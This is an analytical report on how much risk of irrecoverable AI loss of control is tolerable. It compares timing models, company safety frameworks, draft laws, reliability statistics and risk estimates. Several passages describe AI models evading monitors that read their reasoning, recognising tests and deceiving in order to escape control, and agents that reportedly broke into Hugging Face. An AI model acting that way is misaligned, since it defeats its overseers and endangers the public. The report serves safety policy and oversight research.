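Bostrom gives the most detailed treatment of delay. In his basic timing model, the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, while people go on dying. It is best to launch when the remaining risk reaches

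(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1 in 40 per year), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (1 in 1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how fast safety research is going. The table assumes a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best waiting time | Risk accepted at launch |
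|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

He expects safety work to go fastest just after a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study it. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, in many scenarios for months or a few years. He also warns that badly designed pauses could push development underground or into the military, or become permanent bans.

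Suppose a year's delay would allow enough extra work to remove a small risk entirely. The table shows how large that risk must be, under each argument, to justify the delay.

| What a year's delay costs | Whose interests count | Risk that the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| A year of faster growth (Jones, γ = 2) | Everyone, later years discounted | 0.19%, or 1 in 520 |
| A year of faster growth and longer lives (Jones, γ = 2) | Everyone, later years discounted | 0.64%, or 1 in 155 |
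| Deaths before 1,400-year lives become possible (Bostrom) | People alive now | 2.4%, or 1 in 42 |

### Future generations

Counting only people alive now makes delay look expensive, because about one in 40 of them dies in each year of waiting. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would count only the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that background danger against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. If the background danger is h per year and superintelligence would end it, the best launch point is a remaining risk of

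h ÷ (h + r)

If the background danger is 1 in 1,000 per year and safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, the acceptable risk at launch is about 1%, and reaching it from a starting risk of 50% takes nearly 38 years. When only existing people count, the acceptable risk is 19% and the wait is nine years. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more.

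Giving full weight to future people creates a different problem. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that one prominent argument from the interests of future generations would require reducing the risk of existential catastrophe even at extreme cost to people alive now. They argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument and do not need to, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's estimates also support much higher spending.

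### When one side of the scale is enormous

Extinction is such a large loss that avoiding even a small risk of it can seem worth almost any sacrifice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an extinction risk that grows over time but never exceeds one in a million. A planner acting for society would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, particularly if the planner discounted the future only slightly and AI brought fast growth. A regulator who reasoned this way could justify banning nearly anything with a conceivable path to extinction.

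Other assumptions make the benefits just as overwhelming. Unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction if utility is logarithmic, and a 1,400-year lifespan would justify a 97% risk. Each conclusion depends mostly on one assumption: a low discount rate, utility without a ceiling, or a cure for ageing.

Jones's bounded utility is a partial remedy, since it stops wealth from outweighing everything else. It does not limit the value of longer lives, which is why his acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when AI halves the death rate. His model also does not treat extinction as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. A 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would judge extinction to be worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

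## What limits have developers and lawmakers adopted?

No AI developer or legislature appears to have adopted any of these annual limits or one-off totals. Company policies and laws usually describe how bad a harm must be to count, sometimes in deaths or dollars. They use words such as "acceptable" or "foreseeable" to describe how likely it may be.

The first company safety policies date from 2023 and aim to keep risks "at an acceptable level", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish such frameworks and to define which risks they would consider intolerable. Twelve companies have published one. Six that made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so when SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, reviewed them.

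### Thresholds in place of a frequency

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, at which the company must add safeguards or stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

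OpenAI has a second document, written to satisfy Californian and European law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts models into three tiers for loss of control:

- **Tier 1** models can finish complex tasks but fall short of experts, and they deceive people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests.
- **Tier 2** models match a human expert on long tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when a monitor reads their written reasoning.
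- **Tier 3** models outperform the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that they are evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework gives no figure for an acceptable level.

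Google DeepMind's framework has two levels for "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to plan ways around human control. At the lower level, a model could undermine control if nobody took precautions. At the higher level, automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning is no longer enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for these levels because they were "exploratory and intended for illustration only". The study also found that xAI had set a numerical tolerance for catastrophic misuse but none for loss of control. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

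Some thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is met when models advance by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. This threshold measures the speed of research, so a company would still need to estimate how often research at that speed leads to a loss of control.

Error rates on tests are easy to mistake for frequencies. SaferAI suggests that a company could require jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) to succeed less than 1% of the time, and found no company with a limit of that kind. At a 1% success rate, a thousand attempts a year would produce ten successes and a million would produce 10,000, and only some of those would cause harm. A limit on how often a model lies on a benchmark doesn't set a frequency of harm either. A model that lied on 20% of test questions might never try to escape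 control, and one that lied on 1% might lie only when asked about its plans. To convert either rate into a frequency per deployment-year, the developer would need to know how often the dangerous situation arises in service and how often a failure leads to an irrecoverable loss.

### How twelve companies scored

SaferAI assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For each criterion it gave a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Three kinds of criteria concern risk tolerance:

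- whether the company defines, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area
- whether it expresses that risk as severity multiplied by probability
- whether it explains how it chose the level, for example by consulting the public or justifying a departure from other industries' norms

| Company | Whole framework | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
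| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | Below 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Below 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | Below 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | Below 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | Below 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Below 10% |

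Meta scores highest in the last column because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. No company scored above 10% for multiplying severity by probability. OpenAI scored 10% because it quantifies severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but gives no probability. Cohere and NVIDIA came closer to the form of a risk estimate. Cohere rates the likelihood of various harms from Low to Very High, and NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but neither connects its ratings to specific accident scenarios.

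The scores need some care because SaferAI measured companies against a framework that its own researchers had written, and it had helped G42 write its policy. It also scored only what the documents promise, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. A company can also get credit for promises it doesn't keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored, from May 2025, has since been replaced. None of this affects the basic finding about numbers, which anyone can check by reading the documents.

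### A chance per year

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Siméon Campos and colleagues, the basis for SaferAI's criteria, recommends stating a tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. For example, a company might promise to keep the yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage below a set level.

A limit on the product of probability and loss makes no allowance for risk aversion. Under such a limit, a 10% yearly chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of losing $1 trillion.

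For harms that are hard to price, Campos and colleagues propose describing the event in words and setting a number only for its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This form suits irrecoverable loss of control well because the definition already specifies the event, so only the probability remains to be chosen.

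The 10% figure should not be applied to irrecoverable loss of control, because it only illustrates the form of a tolerance and concerns damage that people can repair. A 10% annual tolerance would allow a 65% chance of at least one such event over ten years. The example also does not specify whose models it covers. If five developers each applied 10% to their own models and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one event would be 41% per year. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the tolerance by a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until then, they want developers to publish their own tolerances and consult the public about them.

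The tolerance then determines how good the safeguards must be. Suppose a model above a certain score on hacking tests would enable two damaging attacks on infrastructure a year without safeguards. To stay within 10% per year, the safeguards would have to stop about 95% of the attacks. They would have to stop more if the developer tolerated less risk or the model were more capable. According to Campos and colleagues, fixing any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard standard determines the third. Published frameworks set capability thresholds and describe safeguards, so the tolerance they imply could in principle be calculated, but only by someone who knew how many attacks a model at the threshold would enable.

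### The charge of unjustified confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a framework without such a number assumes that whatever it leaves out is safe. They reviewed versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks dated December 2023 to March 2025. The essay belongs to a series by individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.

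They found that none of the five frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. They think a framework should answer questions such as how likely the company is to overlook a dangerous ability, miss it in testing, or be unable to contain it. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

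Missed abilities could matter more than weak safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's tests detect a dangerous ability 95% of the time. When they do, the developer adds safeguards that cut the risk of irrecoverable loss of control to 1 in a million per deployment-year. When they don't, the model is deployed with a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average risk is about 1 in 20,000, and nearly all of it comes from the missed cases. Making the safeguards ten times better would barely change the average, but halving the share of missed cases would roughly halve it. A framework that specifies safeguards in detail but gives no figure for missed abilities omits the more important number.

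Collman and colleagues also criticise Anthropic for excluding highly persuasive models from its commitments on the grounds that the danger was not well enough understood. A company could reasonably exclude a risk by arguing that its probability is below some figure, but a poor understanding of the risk is a reason to raise or widen the estimate.

Collman and colleagues argue that companies should publish a number even if it is a guess, largely so that others can criticise it. A wide range would show how little the company knew. They also suspect that companies avoid publishing estimates because honest ones would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. That may be true, but the frameworks alone are not enough to confirm it, since a company with no good estimation method would also publish a framework without an estimate.

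OpenAI's later framework addresses part of the criticism by treating capability test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which Collman and colleagues had said companies failed to acknowledge. OpenAI also says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the public still cannot see its probability estimates or the level at which it would refuse to deploy.

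### Pauses and safety cases

A frequency limit would matter most when a company had to decide whether to stop. Anthropic's promises to pause have weakened in stages. An early version of its policy said the company would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic later removed that passage but still promised to pause if it could not meet its own safety standard. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

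Under that rule, two models with the same risk could be treated differently. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing an irrecoverable loss of control, Anthropic might pause if it were well ahead but continue work if a rival were close behind. One argument for this is that a single developer's pause may do little while others continue. A tolerable frequency, however, would set the same limit regardless of what competitors were doing.

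OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had already rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High risk for cybersecurity, which should have triggered protections against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour during heavy internal use. Some experts doubted that OpenAI had implemented these protections properly, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In August OpenAI said that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful behaviour) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned run. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said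 it paused because it needed better monitoring and more evidence of alignment, and did not cite an estimated risk that had crossed a limit.

In September OpenAI went further. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

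According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required safety reviews before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. The company also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. The staged reviews would suit a limit with separate allowances for training and for each year in service, but OpenAI has not published such a limit.

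Safety cases are the most natural place to state a tolerable frequency, because arguing that a system is acceptably safe requires a standard for what is acceptable. In a sketch of possible safety cases, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. The company has not yet said how low that bound would have to be.

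### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The law mostly repeats what companies have written or requires them to follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both. It defines the risks it covers as "foreseeable and material", including any risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. The framework gives no probability figure either, so OpenAI evidently believes that neither set of rules requires one.

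In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had drafted a federal bill and shown it to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the wording mirrors SB 53.

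The table compares these texts with the company frameworks.

| Document | How bad | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Sufficiently minimized" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | "Foreseeable and material", kept to "acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | "Catastrophic harm", without a figure | Attackers "highly unlikely" to get the help they need |
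| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a figure | "Heightened risk" |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | Reduced to "moderate levels" |
| xAI, for misuse | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | "Material and unjustifiable" risk may bring a temporary shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | "Foreseeable, imminent" |

A threshold of 50 deaths with a single phrase for likelihood puts a disaster with 51 deaths in the same class as human extinction. Even a rule based on equal expected deaths would require extinction to be about 160 million times rarer than the smaller disaster.

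"Imminent" may cause more trouble than "foreseeable". Suppose one model has a 50% chance of killing 60 people within a month, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing an irrecoverable loss of control. The first clearly meets the draft's test, but a judge might well decide that the second does not, because the loss is very unlikely on any given day. If one in ten such losses ended in extinction, though, the second model would cause an expected 80,000 deaths a year, compared with 30 for the first. It would also exceed the looser end of Russell's range on extinction by a factor of 1,000. A gradual loss of control might not look imminent until it was too late to prevent.

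The procedure also suits emergencies better than small continuing risks. Independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The developer could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on their findings. The test applies to one model at a time, so it would not limit the total risk from many models that each fell short of it.

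Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that would also let the government halt dangerous models. Senators including John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. OpenAI wants national rules too. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory requirements based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Congress had not passed any AI law when Politico published its report in mid-October.

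AI law has a verbal standard, with no numerical limit or guidance at any level. The legal standard for American reactors is also verbal, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has numerical guidance and estimates for each plant to compare with that guidance.

SB 53 may discourage companies from stating a numerical risk limit. It is hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to keep risks "acceptable", and lawyers already disagree about what would count as a violation. A promise to stay below 1 in 100,000 per deployment-year would give a court something definite to test. Legislators could remove this disadvantage for developers that state a figure by requiring every developer to state one, or by setting one themselves.

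Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. This ban would apply regardless of the estimated risk, much as governments prohibit private citizens from building nuclear weapons. Regulators would still have to decide how much risk to allow from the less capable models that remained legal.

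## Could anyone show that a limit is met?

The simplest evidence would be a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose that each trial has the same chance p of failing and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If each trial independently has a small probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A developer that runs n trials and sees no failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a thousand such trials, the bound is about 1 in 330.

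For the looser end of Russell's range, 1 in 100 million per year, the rule requires 300 million years without an irrecoverable loss of control, which is longer than the time since the first dinosaurs. The actual record is about four years long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. No such loss has happened in that time, but by the same rule this shows only that the chance was below about 53% per year. It also shows very little about future models.

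Simulation could shorten the wait, since a million simulated worlds would need only 300 years each, but nobody knows how to simulate a world faithfully enough. A real-world test cannot include the loss of control itself, because one failure would be the disaster.

Testing a single safeguard is more realistic. If a safeguard may fail in at most 1 in 20,000 escape attempts, 60,000 staged attempts without a failure would be enough. If one attempt got through, the developer would need about 95,000 in total. Even a limit of 1 in 100 million attempts, the allowance for one route in the example of five developers, would take 300 million attempts. At ten seconds each, a thousand machines could finish in five weeks. It would be harder to invent 300 million attempts that differ from one another and resemble what a capable model would do. A million small variations on one trick provide far less evidence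 than a million independent trials.

### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Aviation ran into this problem when computers took over flight controls. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, the most their example allows, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing ten copies at once cuts the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 cuts it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought ten copies was about the most that anyone could afford.

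That last obstacle is smaller for AI, because running more copies of the software takes only computing power. A million copies would bring the average wait down to just over a year, provided each copy faced the same variety of situations as a real system.

Butler and Finelli asked whether engineers could instead test a program, fix each bug they found and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

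Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Large faults show up early, and the small ones that remain take much longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

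They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. AI developers often respond to bad behaviour by training the model further. This changes many of its weights at once, so tests the model passed before the change are weak evidence about how it will behave afterwards.

Thirty thousand clean tests of each of two safeguards would show that neither fails more than once in 10,000 attempts, but their combined failure rate is 1 in 100 million only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, and that other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. Confirming the combined rate directly would take 300 million tests of the two safeguards together.

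According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety equipment standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### A certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to certify AI systems against a numerical limit. A regulator first fixes an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions it covers. The developer then estimates the failure rate from samples, without needing to look inside the model.

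One example is a car's emergency braking system, with a limit of 1 failure in a billion operating hours. The tester takes a picture of a pedestrian, makes many slightly altered copies with glare or lens scratches, and records the highest confidence score the neural network gives any wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the test. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

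The bell curve lets the tester estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample. The margin is harder to get past. It comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²)

pictures for a margin of t at a confidence of 1 − α. With a margin of 1 in a billion and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10^18. At a million pictures a second, the test would take 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no certified result for a real one.

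The method is less suited to language models. When testers add random typing errors to a prompt, the scores often do not follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then fails. In one check the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures, but an error of that size is 2 million times a limit of 1 in a billion. The certificate also covers only random disturbances within the agreed conditions, not deliberate attacks or situations that nobody anticipated.

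### Why a test may not match real use

A program's reliability depends on where people use it. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system fails far more often at some sites than at others, and that nobody could predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Language models are especially sensitive to their surroundings. Levy and Perl cite research in which small formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

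Unlike aircraft software, an AI model may recognise a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity to escape control. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk engineer applies the distinction engineers make between evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare. If developers train a model to pass tests that tempt it to deceive, they may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Even many clean results from such a model would be very weak evidence that it meets a limit.

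### Multiplying along a chain of events

Nuclear engineers estimate the frequency of core damage without waiting for it to happen, by drawing an event tree. The tree starts from something that happens fairly often and follows what could go wrong next. Here is one for AI, with invented figures.

| Step | Chance | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model makes a serious attempt to escape control | | 2 per year |
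| The monitor misses it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 per year |
| Containment fails | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 per year |
| People cannot regain control afterwards | 1 in 10 | 1 in 25,000 per year |

A fault tree works in the other direction, tracing one failure, such as the missed attempt, back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Together, the two trees allow an estimate for an event that has never happened, if someone can supply a figure for each step.

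Many of those figures come from records of pumps and valves when the subject is a reactor, but most come from experts when it is AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from December 2025, describes a way to produce them. The analysts choose a scenario, break it into steps, and estimate each step as if nobody had AI. They then pick a benchmark relevant to each step and ask experts how the estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, a computer draws a random value from the range for each step, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a range for the whole scenario.

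The researchers tried the procedure on nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine security experts made estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight, the researchers used language models instead of experts. In the one scenario that both estimated, the language models gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. The researchers have not yet compared any of the nine attack models with real incidents, and they treat the steps as independent for simplicity.

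Splitting a question into steps may not improve the answer. Experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, but that agreement can be misleading. If they agree on every step and still disagree about the total, the disagreement is about how the steps fit together, which the organisers decided for them. A model of cyberattacks might leave out that successful attacks attract more attackers, or that defenders spend more after heavy losses. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for both, although nobody can then check how they did so.

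Loss of control is much harder to model than cyberattacks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) argues that every stage of the procedure fails for loss of control. Security researchers have a standard list of the steps in an attack and decades of data, but there is no equivalent list for loss of control. No such catastrophe has happened yet, and tests of whether a model is inclined to evade control are still too immature to rely on.

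### A 12.8% estimate

A preprint posted in June 2026 nevertheless estimates a 12.8% probability of loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. Spread evenly over 44 years, that is about 1 in 320 per year.

The calculation uses a bow-tie diagram, which has a fault tree on the left, the accident in the middle and an event tree on the right. On the left are six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. For deceptive AI, for example, the threat has a 20% probability and the three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, which gives

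0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The six threats add up to about 12.4%, and the random draws raise this slightly because some of the ranges extend further up than down.

The interval is far too narrow. Its top is only 1.3 times its bottom, whereas in the NRC's example for a reactor's core damage frequency, the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. The main cause is that the computer draws each of the 23 inputs independently, so a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. The errors are probably in the same direction, because someone who is too optimistic about one barrier is likely to be too optimistic about the rest, and because some barriers, such as limits on computing power, appear under several threats.

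In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, moving only the six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges together gives 8.2%, and moving them to the top gives 17.9%. Moving all 23 inputs together gives about 4% at the bottom and about 30% at the top.

Even 4% to 30% reflects only the input ranges that the analysts chose, and the evidence for those is thin. For many inputs, the analysts acknowledge that no source gives the figure directly. The 50% to 70% failure rate for sealed test environments, for instance, rests partly on a role-playing game in which one person tries to talk another into letting an imaginary AI out. Other inputs come from published estimates of AI catastrophe, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% by 2070. The analysts count the preprint's agreement with expert estimates in its favour, but agreement was likely when inputs came from the same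 experts.

The preprint's reassuring result about consequences is a mistake. It gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that people would usually limit the damage. But its formula has already multiplied that figure by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by 12.8% gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six overlapping consequences.

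The 12.8% also covers losses that people recover from. The nearest match to an irrecoverable loss is the branch in which AI permanently imposes non-human values. Its two barriers fail 60% and 65% of the time, so its probability is about 5% by 2070, or 1 in 860 per year.

### How far the estimates are from the limits

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* The table compares the estimates with the looser end of Russell's range.

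| Estimate | Event | Per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% in ten years | Extinction | More than 1 in 95 | 1 million |
| June 2026 preprint, 12.8% by 2070 | Loss of control | 1 in 320 | 310,000 |
| The same, 5% by 2070 | Permanent rule by non-human values | 1 in 860 | 120,000 |

Russell's limit is for extinction, so only the first row is a direct comparison. But if people regard survival without control as half as bad as extinction, the limit for loss of control is at most twice as loose, which makes little difference to gaps this large. The MIRI essay gives NASA's maximum acceptable chance of killing the crew as 1 in 270 per mission. Under Hubinger's figure, everyone on Earth would face nearly three times that risk every year.

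Hubinger may well be wrong, but the limit is so low that doubting him is not enough to show it is met. Someone who gives his view a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right, and thinks there is otherwise no danger, should still put the risk at about 1 in 95,000 per year, roughly a thousand times the limit. To get below the limit, they would have to be more than 99.9999% sure he is wrong. Few people can honestly claim that much confidence about a technology that changes every few months.

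### Do such estimates carry any information?

One objection is that these figures look like measurements but are only opinions. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so forecasters never learn whether their estimates are any good. The estimates also vary widely. Gladstone AI's 2024 report for the US State Department put the probability of loss of control over superintelligent systems at 10% to 80%.

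Writers in the Breakthrough Journal argue more broadly against quoting a "p(doom)". They have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they argue that people should examine the actual paths to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures. They do not claim that AI is safe, but they think the safety debate dwells on far-fetched extinction scenarios at the expense of plausible catastrophes, such as criminals or governments misusing AI.

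The best reply is that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a typical argument between two people about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. One fears a scenario with more than a million deaths, and the other thinks its probability is about 5% and considers that acceptable. Any company that declares its safeguards sufficient has also judged how likely such a scenario is and what probability is acceptable, whether or not it publishes those judgements.

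A rough figure can also be enough for some decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says he is very unsure how likely extinction from AI is. But in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains the case for recruiting mathematicians to AI safety by noting that cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. That argument needs an estimate of how much the work would help, which is hardly easier to produce than an estimate of the total risk.

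The history of nuclear power gives some support to early, imperfect estimates. Critics attacked the Reactor Safety Study after 1975, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from small faults rather than the huge pipe breaks regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island began with small faults a few weeks after the NRC's criticism.

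The objectors are right that nobody could use such estimates to show compliance with a limit of 1 in 100 million. The estimates are more useful as evidence that a limit is not met. If most informed guesses exceed a limit by a factor of thousands, a developer that claims to meet it has a great deal to explain, even if every guess is rough.

### Near misses and the accident record

Nuclear regulators have never had many accidents to count, so they study near misses. Since 1979 the NRC has analysed events at American reactors and estimated how close each came to core damage. It calls an event a precursor if the chance of core damage, given what had already gone wrong, was at least 1 in a million. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

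Adding up these chances gives a frequency. If 100 reactors had ten precursors in a year, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of core-damage accidents that year would be 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A regulator can compare this figure with the plants' own estimates.

Precursors can also reveal a fault before it causes an accident. In 1977 a valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. The same combination damaged the reactor at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, because the operators there had not been taught the lesson.

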